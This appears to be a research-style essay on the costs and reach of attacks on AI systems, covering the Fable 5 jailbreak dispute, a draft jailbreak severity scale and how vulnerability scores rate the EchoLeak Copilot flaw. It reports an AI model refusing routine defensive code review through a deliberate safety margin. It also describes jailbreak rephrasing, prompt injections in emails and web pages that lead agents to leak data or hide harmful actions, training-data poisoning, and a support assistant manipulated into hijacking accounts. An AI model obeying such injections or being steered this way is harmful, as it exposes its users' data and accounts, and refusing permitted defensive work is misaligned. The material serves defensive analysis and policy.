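Known attacks don't provide a reliable estimate of cost per victim. Timm and colleagues mention lone attackers who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings. Dividing the cost of a jailbreak by the number of people hurt in such cases would be misleading, because it is unclear how much the model contributed, and people can get help with many parts of a plan without a jailbreak. The calculation would also leave out everyone who used a jailbreak and harmed nobody.

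The fixed cost is also uncertain, but much less so than the number of victims, which could be zero or several hundred. When Timm and colleagues varied how strictly an attacker screens candidates, the typical cost of a first jailbreak ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about a twelvefold difference at most.

### How each attack spreads its cost

The cost per attacker falls as more attackers share a jailbreak, but this is different from the cost per victim. The attackers don't have to act together, since one person can publish the jailbreak and others can use it months later.

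The cost per victim of an injection falls as more agents read it. Ten times as many readers reduce that cost as much as a tenfold higher success rate, so an attacker with a mediocre injection may gain more by placing it on a busier page than by improving its wording. The same applies to false news, except that each post mainly affects one company's shares.

A poisoned model could spread the cost over millions of users, but the attacker has to pay months in advance without knowing whether the poison will reach a model. If only one campaign in ten succeeds, the expected cost per victim is ten times as high as in a successful campaign. Less common languages may be easier to attack because, as Graf and colleagues point out, there is less text to compete with, although such an attack would also reach fewer people.

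A hijacked component already has users. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions. People who use those packages could install the malware without having heard of LiteLLM. The attackers didn't have to persuade anyone to install it, whereas AIR had to advertise its skill.

### How stable is the ranking?

Some of the numbers needed to rank the attacks are missing, so the next table uses assumed values of 1,000 readers for the injection and the news post, $10,000 spent on Nx, and 100 victims of the poisoned model. For the injection's success rate, it uses 16%, the rate at which the competition's attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro. The last column is calculated as if the victims of the skill, the injection and the poisoned model accumulated evenly over 30 days.

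| Attack | Spending / victims | Cost per victim | With a tenth of the share compromised | Stopped after one day instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news post | $0.43 / 620 | 0.07 cents | 0.7 cents | 0.07 cents |
| New malicious skill | $1,000 / 26,000 | 4 cents | 38 cents | $1.15 |
| Prompt injection | $31 / 160 | 19 cents | $1.94 | $5.81 |
| Hijacked package (Nx) | $10,000 / 1,000 | $10 | $100 | $10 |
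| Poisoned web comments | $1,900 / 100 | $19 | $190 | $570 |

The ranking stays the same if the share compromised falls tenfold for every attack, but adjacent attacks can swap places if it falls for only one. A tenfold fall for the skill alone raises its cost to 38 cents per victim, above the injection's 19 cents. The same fall for the hijacked package alone raises its cost to $100 per victim, above the poisoned comments' $19.

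A fix after one day makes no difference to the false news post or to Nx. The agents trade within minutes of the post, and the registry removed the malicious Nx versions in about four hours. That quick removal is largely why Nx looks expensive in the table. If those versions had stayed up for 30 days and the number of victims had kept growing at the same rate, there would have been 180,000 victims at less than 6 cents each.

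The injection's rank depends mostly on how many people read it. With ten readers it costs about $19 per victim, as much as the poisoned comments, and with 100,000 readers it costs 0.2 cents and ranks second. The cost per victim of poisoning is just as sensitive to how many people encounter the trigger. The figure of 100 victims is based on one user in 10,000 encountering it. If one in 100 did, the cost per victim would fall from $19 to 19 cents. A backdoor that cost $3.8 million to plant, however, would still cost at least $385 per victim, even if all 10,000 people who encountered the trigger became victims.

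Only the false news post's rank is fairly secure, since it stays first as long as at least about 20 agents read the post. Its victims may also lose the least, or even make money, while people hit by the Nx malware lost passwords and keys.

### Wide attacks attract attention

The more victims an attack has, the more likely it is that one of them will notice. If each victim independently has a chance d of reporting the attack, the chance that at least one of V victims does so is

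1 − (1 − d)^V

If one victim in 1,000 reports the attack, an attack with 100 victims has about a 10% chance of being reported, and an attack with 10,000 victims is almost certain to be reported.

PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, or one for every 3,600 to 9,200 downloads, depending on which download count is right. At that rate, a malicious package with 500 downloads would have a 5–13% chance of drawing at least one report. This estimate is rough because people often report a problem after hearing about it from somebody else. But it suggests that an attacker who spreads malware across many small packages could avoid much of the attention that a popular one attracts. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects every day and can't easily check them all itself, so it relies partly on outside researchers.

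Some attackers try to get as many installations as possible before anyone notices. Unit 42 describes a publisher on the skill marketplace ClawHub who put identical malicious code into most of their skills. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reports that the attackers published two malicious versions of the package in roughly half an hour.

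Most scenarios in Gray Swan's competition required the agent to hide the harmful action from its user, and the agent's log may be too long for anyone to read. Victims can't report an attack they don't notice, so an injection hidden this way could reach many more people before anyone complains than malware that crashes their computers would.

### A central fix protects everyone, but only from then on

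When many people depend on one provider, that provider can protect them all at once. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined the malicious versions after about 40 minutes. By then, FutureSearch had counted about 47,000 downloads. At the same pace, a full day would have brought about 1.5 million.

Researchers can speed up such fixes by telling providers what they find. Timm and colleagues gave companies the full details of their jailbreaks before publishing, and Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the injections that had worked against their models. For poisoning, Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments from web pages before training, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with suspicion. If the makers of a large public dataset did this, they would protect every model trained on it.

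LiteLLM (2026) reported that the malicious versions had been deleted by 16:00 UTC, less than six hours after the first one appeared, but any keys they had already copied remained usable until their owners replaced them. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, therefore advises developers to treat an affected computer as already broken into. He cites research by the security company Qualys on a campaign whose malware stole credentials even when the user cancelled the installation partway through. In some documented cases, attackers who stole credentials this way gained administrator access to cloud accounts within days.

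Users can also protect themselves before a central fix arrives. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software and its dependencies, were unaffected because the image pinned specific versions. The malicious versions of MemOS appeared over about three and a half hours and contained code for publishing infected copies of other packages, but no onward spread had been observed when 林 reported on the malware.

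### Access still has to be worth something

A stolen password counts as a victim in these calculations even if the thief never uses it. For an attacker who wants money, the more relevant figure is the cost per victim who brings in money:

cost per paying victim = (cost per victim + cost of follow-up) / share who pay

If a stolen set of credentials costs $10 and the attacker profits from one in 20, each profitable victim costs him $200. If he also spends half an hour on each set, at $25 an hour, the cost rises to $450. The follow-up work then costs more than the theft, so a cheaper way of breaking in would help him less than a cheaper way of sorting through what he has stolen.

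An attack on Instagram in mid-2026 illustrates this selection. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hackers had persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's accounts to new email addresses, which let them reset the passwords. Each account took a separate conversation, so the attack counts as targeted under Herley's definition, although the conversations were short. The hackers said they had taken several short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Most people's account names would be worth far less, so thieves who wanted to sell them had little reason to take every account they could. Meta said it had fixed the problem, which would have blocked the attack on all accounts at once.

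The hackers weren't only after money. Some of the hijacked Instagram accounts displayed pro-Iranian images and messages, which required only access to the accounts and an audience.

### Counting combined attacks once

Many attacks combine more than one of the four kinds. AIR's skill reached its users through the supply chain, but the attack was also a prompt injection, because the harmful instruction was on a web page that the agent read. The Amazon Q attack also used a hijacked component to deliver a malicious prompt. A poisoned model may need an injection to supply its trigger. Statistics that list such an attack under both kinds count its victims twice.

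A better approach is to count each victim once, at the point where the harm occurs, and to add up the attacker's costs from every stage. For an attack with two stages and a negligible marginal cost, this gives

cost per victim = (F₁ + F₂) / (N × s₁ × s₂)

where s₂ is the share of targets compromised in the first stage that also succumb to the second. Suppose a skill costs $1,000 to spread and an injection costs $31 to write. If 10,000 people see the skill, 10% install it and the injection works on 60% of their agents, there are 600 victims at $1.72 each. Counting the 1,000 installations as victims of a supply-chain attack and the 600 agents as victims of an injection would give a total of 1,600, which is far too high.

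LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. PyPI warns that attackers can use tokens stolen from one package's users to hijack other packages. When attacks are linked in this way, the cost of the first break-in should be counted once for the whole campaign, because counting it in full for each package would overstate the cost of the later attacks. Similarly, a developer whose computer installed malicious versions of both the scanner and LiteLLM should count as one victim, regardless of the number of downloads.

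## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the proposed severity scale

Developers and governments have to judge how serious a jailbreak is without knowing how many people it will harm. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed sharply about the severity of one jailbreak, and the dispute took one of the most capable AI models offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic then worked with other companies to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale covers how much a jailbreak helps attackers and how easily they can use it, but leaves the number of people they could harm mostly to the assessor's discretion.

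### How a jailbreak led to export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) stopped it from helping with most hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners in its Project Glasswing for defensive security work.

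Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Officials asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and the agency confirmed that the safeguards could be stripped away. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

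On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both models were now subject to export controls. No foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison, whose script was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

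Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and most of the evidence about the government's reasons comes from anonymous officials. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites one who said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (most accounts name Fable 5), and that the government acted after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a similar account in public. He wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the government had imposed the controls "reluctantly".

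Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a further worry that a Chinese organisation might have obtained Mythos. Semafor could not establish which organisation or how it had gained access. This worry would help explain why the order applied only to foreigners, since a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal. But this restriction is weak evidence about the motive, because export controls always apply only to foreigners.

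### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other models could find without a jailbreak. Before the release, outside experts and Anthropic's own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so if governments recalled models for this reason, they would halt nearly all new releases.

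However, the safeguards had not held completely before the release. According to Anthropic's own report on the model, cited in the think tank Center for a New American Security's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the Institute extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

Anthropic showed the report on Amazon's technique to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who says she wasn't paid. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris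 considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks a model that couldn't do it would be worse at fixing bugs. A script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack the repair should prevent, so the same output can be useful to both attackers and defenders.

Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had written code demonstrating an exploit for only one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

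Anthropic said Fable 5 had refused such a routine request because the company had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in this "safety margin", more serious if it unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and most serious if it is universal. It placed Amazon's technique in the minor group.

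Fortune (2026) reports that officials rejected this argument and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that weaker models could match the examples in Amazon's report. The NSA was apparently considering how much of the protection someone could remove, and a few easy examples don't show what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos. Without the NSA's evidence, outsiders can't tell which side was right.

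The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

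### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute lasted longer partly because the two sides had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of a scale for rating such jailbreaks, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose own researchers reported the jailbreak.

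The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the points. The Chinese technology site 新智元 lists the number of points for each axis in *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026).

| Axis | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0–4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
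| Breadth | 0–2 | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for several kinds of task, such as finding flaws and writing malware |
| Ease of weaponization | 0–2 | Needs a lot of skilled manual work | One prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | 0–2 | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

Two of the axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers along with a few right ones scores lower on capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell which are right.

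A jailbreak can score up to ten points, including up to four for capability gain. If capability gain scores zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is. Without this rule, a famous prompt that gets a model to explain a textbook attack could score six points on the other axes, although it gives attackers nothing new. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-0, a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4.

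新智元 applies the rule to Amazon's technique, rates it CJS-0 and concludes that Fable 5 did not need to go offline. This conclusion depends on Anthropic's view of the capability gain, which officials disputed. With the scale, the two sides would at least have argued about whether other available models can do everything the jailbreak unlocks, which both could test.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 5³ = 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak, and a team with limited staff should deal with one critical finding before dozens of low ones. But the points that determine the level are added together, so one extra point may leave a jailbreak at the same level or move it to the next, making it appear several times as serious.

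The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, it exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to patch, or it becomes much more harmful when combined with other known jailbreaks. A fixed minimum makes it harder for a developer to play down a jailbreak of its own model. It also favours caution, since leaving attackers with a working tool is worse than wasting some staff time on an overrated jailbreak. But the developer can still choose low scores on the individual axes, and a zero for capability gain ends the assessment.

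### The same output at different times

Anthropic illustrates the capability gain axis by imagining that a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that much server software uses. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on affected machines.

According to 新智元, the jailbreak would rate CJS-4 if an ordinary user had obtained this result in December 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find the flaw. It would rate CJS-2 if a security expert had needed an elaborate prompt. 新智元 attributes the lower rating to what the expert already knew, but a prompt that takes expertise to write would also score lower on ease and discoverability. Today the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model's output is essentially the same in all three cases.

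A rating is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment. As public tools improve, a jailbreak can fall from CJS-3 to CJS-0 even if the prompt and the model's behavior stay the same. A rating of CJS-0 means that the jailbreak adds nothing to the danger, though the software flaw it helps exploit may still be harmful. For example, a company that never installed the update for Log4Shell is as exposed as it was in 2021.

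The comparison with existing tools also means that one careless developer can lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks for other developers' models. Once a widely available model helps with a hacking task without a jailbreak, a jailbreak that unlocks the same help from a better-protected model gives attackers no capability gain. That is reasonable for a single incident, because attackers can use the less protected model instead. But a long series of CJS-0 ratings could mean either that jailbreaks have become less useful or that dangerous help has become easier to get elsewhere.

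### Where the number of victims enters

None of the four axes counts the people an attacker could harm. Breadth comes closest, and Anthropic writes that a technique that generalises can let an attacker "hit many targets". But breadth points depend on how many different vulnerabilities or tasks the jailbreak works for. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if the affected program has 500 million users.

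Ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how many attackers can use a jailbreak. For example, the cost estimates by Timm and colleagues, from $58 to more than $14,000, would be relevant to discoverability. More attackers often means more victims, but a widely shared jailbreak may harm nobody.

Suppose one jailbreak helps attackers find several types of flaw in 20 small programs with 500 users each. It scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 1 on each of the other axes, for a total of 7. Another helps them find one flaw in a program with 100 million users. It scores 0 for breadth and the same as the first on every other axis, for a total of 5. The first jailbreak gets the higher score, even though it exposes 10,000 people and the second exposes 100 million.

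Breadth is a reasonable proxy for reach when an attacker needs a different exploit for each small group of users, as in the attacks on rarely used software that Carlini and colleagues expect. It is a poor proxy when one exploit works on everyone, so the scale is least sensitive to reach for the most scalable attacks.

Anthropic deals with this problem mainly by letting assessors use their discretion to raise a jailbreak's level. Its first example of a reason to do so is a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the jailbreak that revealed it is narrow or unreliable. The definition of the highest score for capability gain also considers consequences. In its June outline of the scale, Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. However, the draft doesn't define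 "widely deployed" or specify how many levels to add. Two assessors who disagree by one level would disagree several-fold about how serious the jailbreak is.

Giving every jailbreak a victim count would be impractical, because when a jailbreak provides general help with hacking, nobody knows which software the attackers will choose. If the jailbreak has already revealed a particular flaw, though, an assessor can find out roughly how many people use the affected program.

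Some other rating systems include a different kind of reach. *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is a method from 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks. It uses the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × companies + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of the tested companies, models and forbidden subjects for which the jailbreak works, and the last is the average quality of the answers, also from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95 out of 10. Forty per cent of the maximum score depends on transfer between models, which has no axis of its own in Anthropic's draft. The score still doesn't measure the number of victims, and weighting each model by its number of users wouldn't change that, because the users of a jailbroken model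 are the potential attackers.

### Who should report and rate jailbreaks

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its four axes partly overlap with Anthropic's. "Universality" resembles breadth. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the output is, taking into account whether people could already get it elsewhere. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt, so it also concerns attackers. "Depth" has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that keep working through a long conversation or agent task.

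CNAS wants the government to do the rating. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and choose a response proportionate to the risk. Testing other models would have directly addressed the main disagreement in June. CNAS also suggests the government could help protect the systems attackers are likely to target, which would require some idea of who the victims might be.

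*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the obstacles facing people who find jailbreaks. Many developers give them no official way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first sign confidentiality agreements that can stop them from ever publishing their findings. Those agreements may also prevent researchers from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

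Google says reporting programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also suspect that developers are reluctant to acknowledge reports because a written record of a known danger could help somebody sue them for negligence.

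After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a separate channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this channel and Anthropic's other programme to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks, and want similar channels for other dangers.

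They support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it beyond hacking. They object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, often under unpublished rules, because a low grade protects the company's reputation. In the short term, they propose published criteria and appeals to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in public statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and allow publication after a limited period for fixes. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to this centre, although developers don't have to respond.

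Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes a common scale but warns against relying on a single number, as many organisations have with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws. Its main criticism is that Anthropic's axes leave out what the model can do where it is deployed. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. This criticism is strongest when an attacker tampers with somebody else's system. An attacker who gets a working exploit from a jailbroken model can use that exploit elsewhere, so the model's permissions matter less.

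Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, because customers would distrust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests combining the CJS scale with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit software security organisation. The article's writer is a founding member of the OWASP scoring project, and so has an interest in the outcome. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which might make the two systems easier to combine.

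Anthropic asked for comments on its draft and said it expected to revise it. In late November 2026, its page still described the scale as an early draft. No revised version seems to have appeared since, and no other developer or government seems to have announced adopting it.

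## How software vulnerability scores and laws count reach

Security teams also need to rank ordinary software flaws, because they can't fix them all at once. Most of the systems they use don't count how many people a flaw exposes. The draft scale for jailbreaks leaves that mainly to the assessor's discretion. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has ratings under several of these systems, so it is useful for comparing them.

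### The EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search its user's email and company files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential material to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

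*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June, and Microsoft knew of no attacks that had used it. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, but this is only a rough guide to the flaw's reach, because adoption probably grew afterwards and the attack could work only on employees whose questions led Copilot to the email. An attacker could have emailed every address he could find, since each extra email would have cost almost nothing.

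### A severity score that leaves out the number of customers

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. As Matsuoka notes, Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). Both used CVSS version 3.1 and agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw remotely, without an account or the user's help. According to the flaw's entry in a public database (GCVE, 2025), Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the NVD assumed neither.

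The score combines one number for how easy the flaw is to exploit (3.9 in both assessments) with another for its impact:

NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

The factor of 1.08 applies when damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The calculation doesn't include the number of customers, so the scores would be the same if only ten companies used Copilot.

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, didn't change this. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the official specification, lists the "number of customers impacted" among the factors outside its scope. It adds an Automatable field, which records whether attackers can reliably automate four steps across many targets: finding them, preparing the exploit, delivering it and setting it off. This comes close to Herley's idea of a scalable attack, but the field is optional and never affects the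 score.

The CVSS score does partly reflect how much extra work each additional target takes. A flaw counts as harder to exploit if the attacker has to get around a defence such as a shuffled memory layout, or has to steal a new secret for each target. CVSS also gives higher scores to flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet than to those that require physical access, on the grounds that more people could carry out the attack, not that more people could be victims of it.

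Leaving out reach makes sense for an organisation deciding what to fix on its own computers. A hospital gains little from knowing how many other hospitals have the same flaw, but Microsoft needs to know how many of its customers are exposed because it has to protect them all. FIRST expects organisations to consider such facts alongside the score, but a single Copilot customer can't easily find out how many others there are.

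CVSS also gives little weight to Microsoft's ability to fix the service centrally. An optional adjustment in version 3.1 lowers Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.1 because an official fix existed and there was no proven exploit code. The adjustment would be the same if thousands of customers had to install the fix themselves. Version 4.0 drops the adjustment for fixes and adds an optional field for how much effort customers need to respond, but this field doesn't affect the score.

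### Repair deadlines that depend on automation

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to a decision, such as "defer" or "immediate". CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes separate versions for organisations that make software, those that use it and those that coordinate the response to a flaw. For makers and coordinators, SSVC combines how easily attacks can be automated with "value density", which is how much an attacker gains control of with each successful attack. It calls a flaw "laborious" to exploit if attacks are hard to automate and each yields little, "efficient" if attacks are easy to automate or each yields a lot, but not both, and "super effective" if both are true.

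Value density measures how much one successful attack exposes, not how many systems attackers can reach. A central email server has high value density because one break-in exposes many people's messages. An email program on one person's computer has low value density, even if a billion people use the same program. For EchoLeak, one successful attack exposed what one employee could see. Because attackers could automate it, the flaw would rate as "efficient" if that employee could see very little and "super effective" if they could see most of the company's secrets.

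SSVC's questions for coordinators also include whether several suppliers' products have the flaw, and CERT/CC is more likely to get involved if they do. This is a limited count of reach because it covers the suppliers but not their customers.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own version of SSVC, which covers automation but not value density, and adds questions about an organisation's mission and the public's well-being (CISA, 2022). In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) made automation one of four factors that set binding repair deadlines for civilian federal agencies. The others are whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already known to have used the flaw, and whether the flaw gives them partial or total control. Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. They no longer have to set priorities by CVSS score,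 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

The table, based on CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, shows the deadlines for flaws that attackers are not yet known to have used.

| Affected system and attacker's control | Attack can't be automated | Attack can be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Not publicly exposed, partial or total control | Next scheduled upgrade | 60 days |
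| Publicly exposed, partial control | 60 days | 14 days |
| Publicly exposed, total control | 14 days | 3 days |

The other three factors can combine in eight ways, including those for flaws that attackers already use, and automation shortens the deadline in six of them. Automation therefore affects which flaws agencies fix first, but it doesn't affect the CVSS 4.0 score.

In its assessment of EchoLeak dated 14 June 2025, CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, but it found no sign of exploitation. Under the new rules, agencies would have three days to fix the flaw if Copilot counts as publicly exposed and 60 days if it doesn't. Either classification is defensible, because only employees could log in to Copilot, but anyone could send an email that it would read. Agencies would have had nothing to repair, since Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

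AI makes it harder to say which attacks can be automated. Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, point out that the CVSS field doesn't specifically address automation by AI. They propose rating how much effort it would take to use AI for each of the four steps, from 0 (ready-made tools exist) to 3 (even the training data is hard to produce). The flaw's overall rating is the lowest of the four, so one easy step makes the whole attack look easy. This makes the overall rating a poor guide to scalability. If AI can find targets effortlessly but a person still has to carry out each break-in, the overall rating is 0 even though each additional attack takes a lot of work. The highest of the four ratings would be more informative.

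FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary (FedRAMP, 2026). This is a sensible precaution as AI gets better at tailoring attacks. But if nearly every flaw is rated automatable, this rating no longer helps anyone decide which to fix first.

### Predicted and known exploitation

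The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days (GitHub, 2024). Empirical Security, the company that builds it, argues in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 can cover more than half of all published flaws, although attackers use only a small fraction of them. Version 5, announced for June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. On a test of how well it ranked exploited flaws above others, it scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

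An EPSS estimate is the probability that a flaw will be exploited, so it doesn't measure whether an attack hits one company or thousands. Popularity probably affects the estimate indirectly, because attackers prefer widely used software. But a flaw with a 50% chance of exploitation and 1,000 exposed users still ranks far above one with a 1% chance and a million exposed users. Multiplying the chance by the number of exposed users would reverse that order, giving 500 for the first flaw and 10,000 for the second.

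On 16 November 2026, EPSS estimated a 7.2% chance that EchoLeak would be exploited within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of flaws. Microsoft had fixed it 18 months earlier, so although somebody might still try the attack, it could no longer harm Copilot's users. EPSS is more useful for software that customers update themselves, because old versions stay in use for years.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, started in 2021, records flaws that attackers have used. For the new repair deadlines, a flaw is either in the catalogue or not, so one used against a single company counts as much as one used against a million computers. EchoLeak has no known attacks, so it falls outside what the catalogue is meant to record.

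A lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that none happened when the flaw is in a hosted AI service than when it is in a program on a customer's own computer. Matsuoka describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The agent could send a user's private emails to an attacker directly from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace on the user's computer or in the employer's security logs. There is no evidence that anyone used ShadowLeak against real victims either, but victims would have had little chance of noticing.

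### What each system includes about EchoLeak

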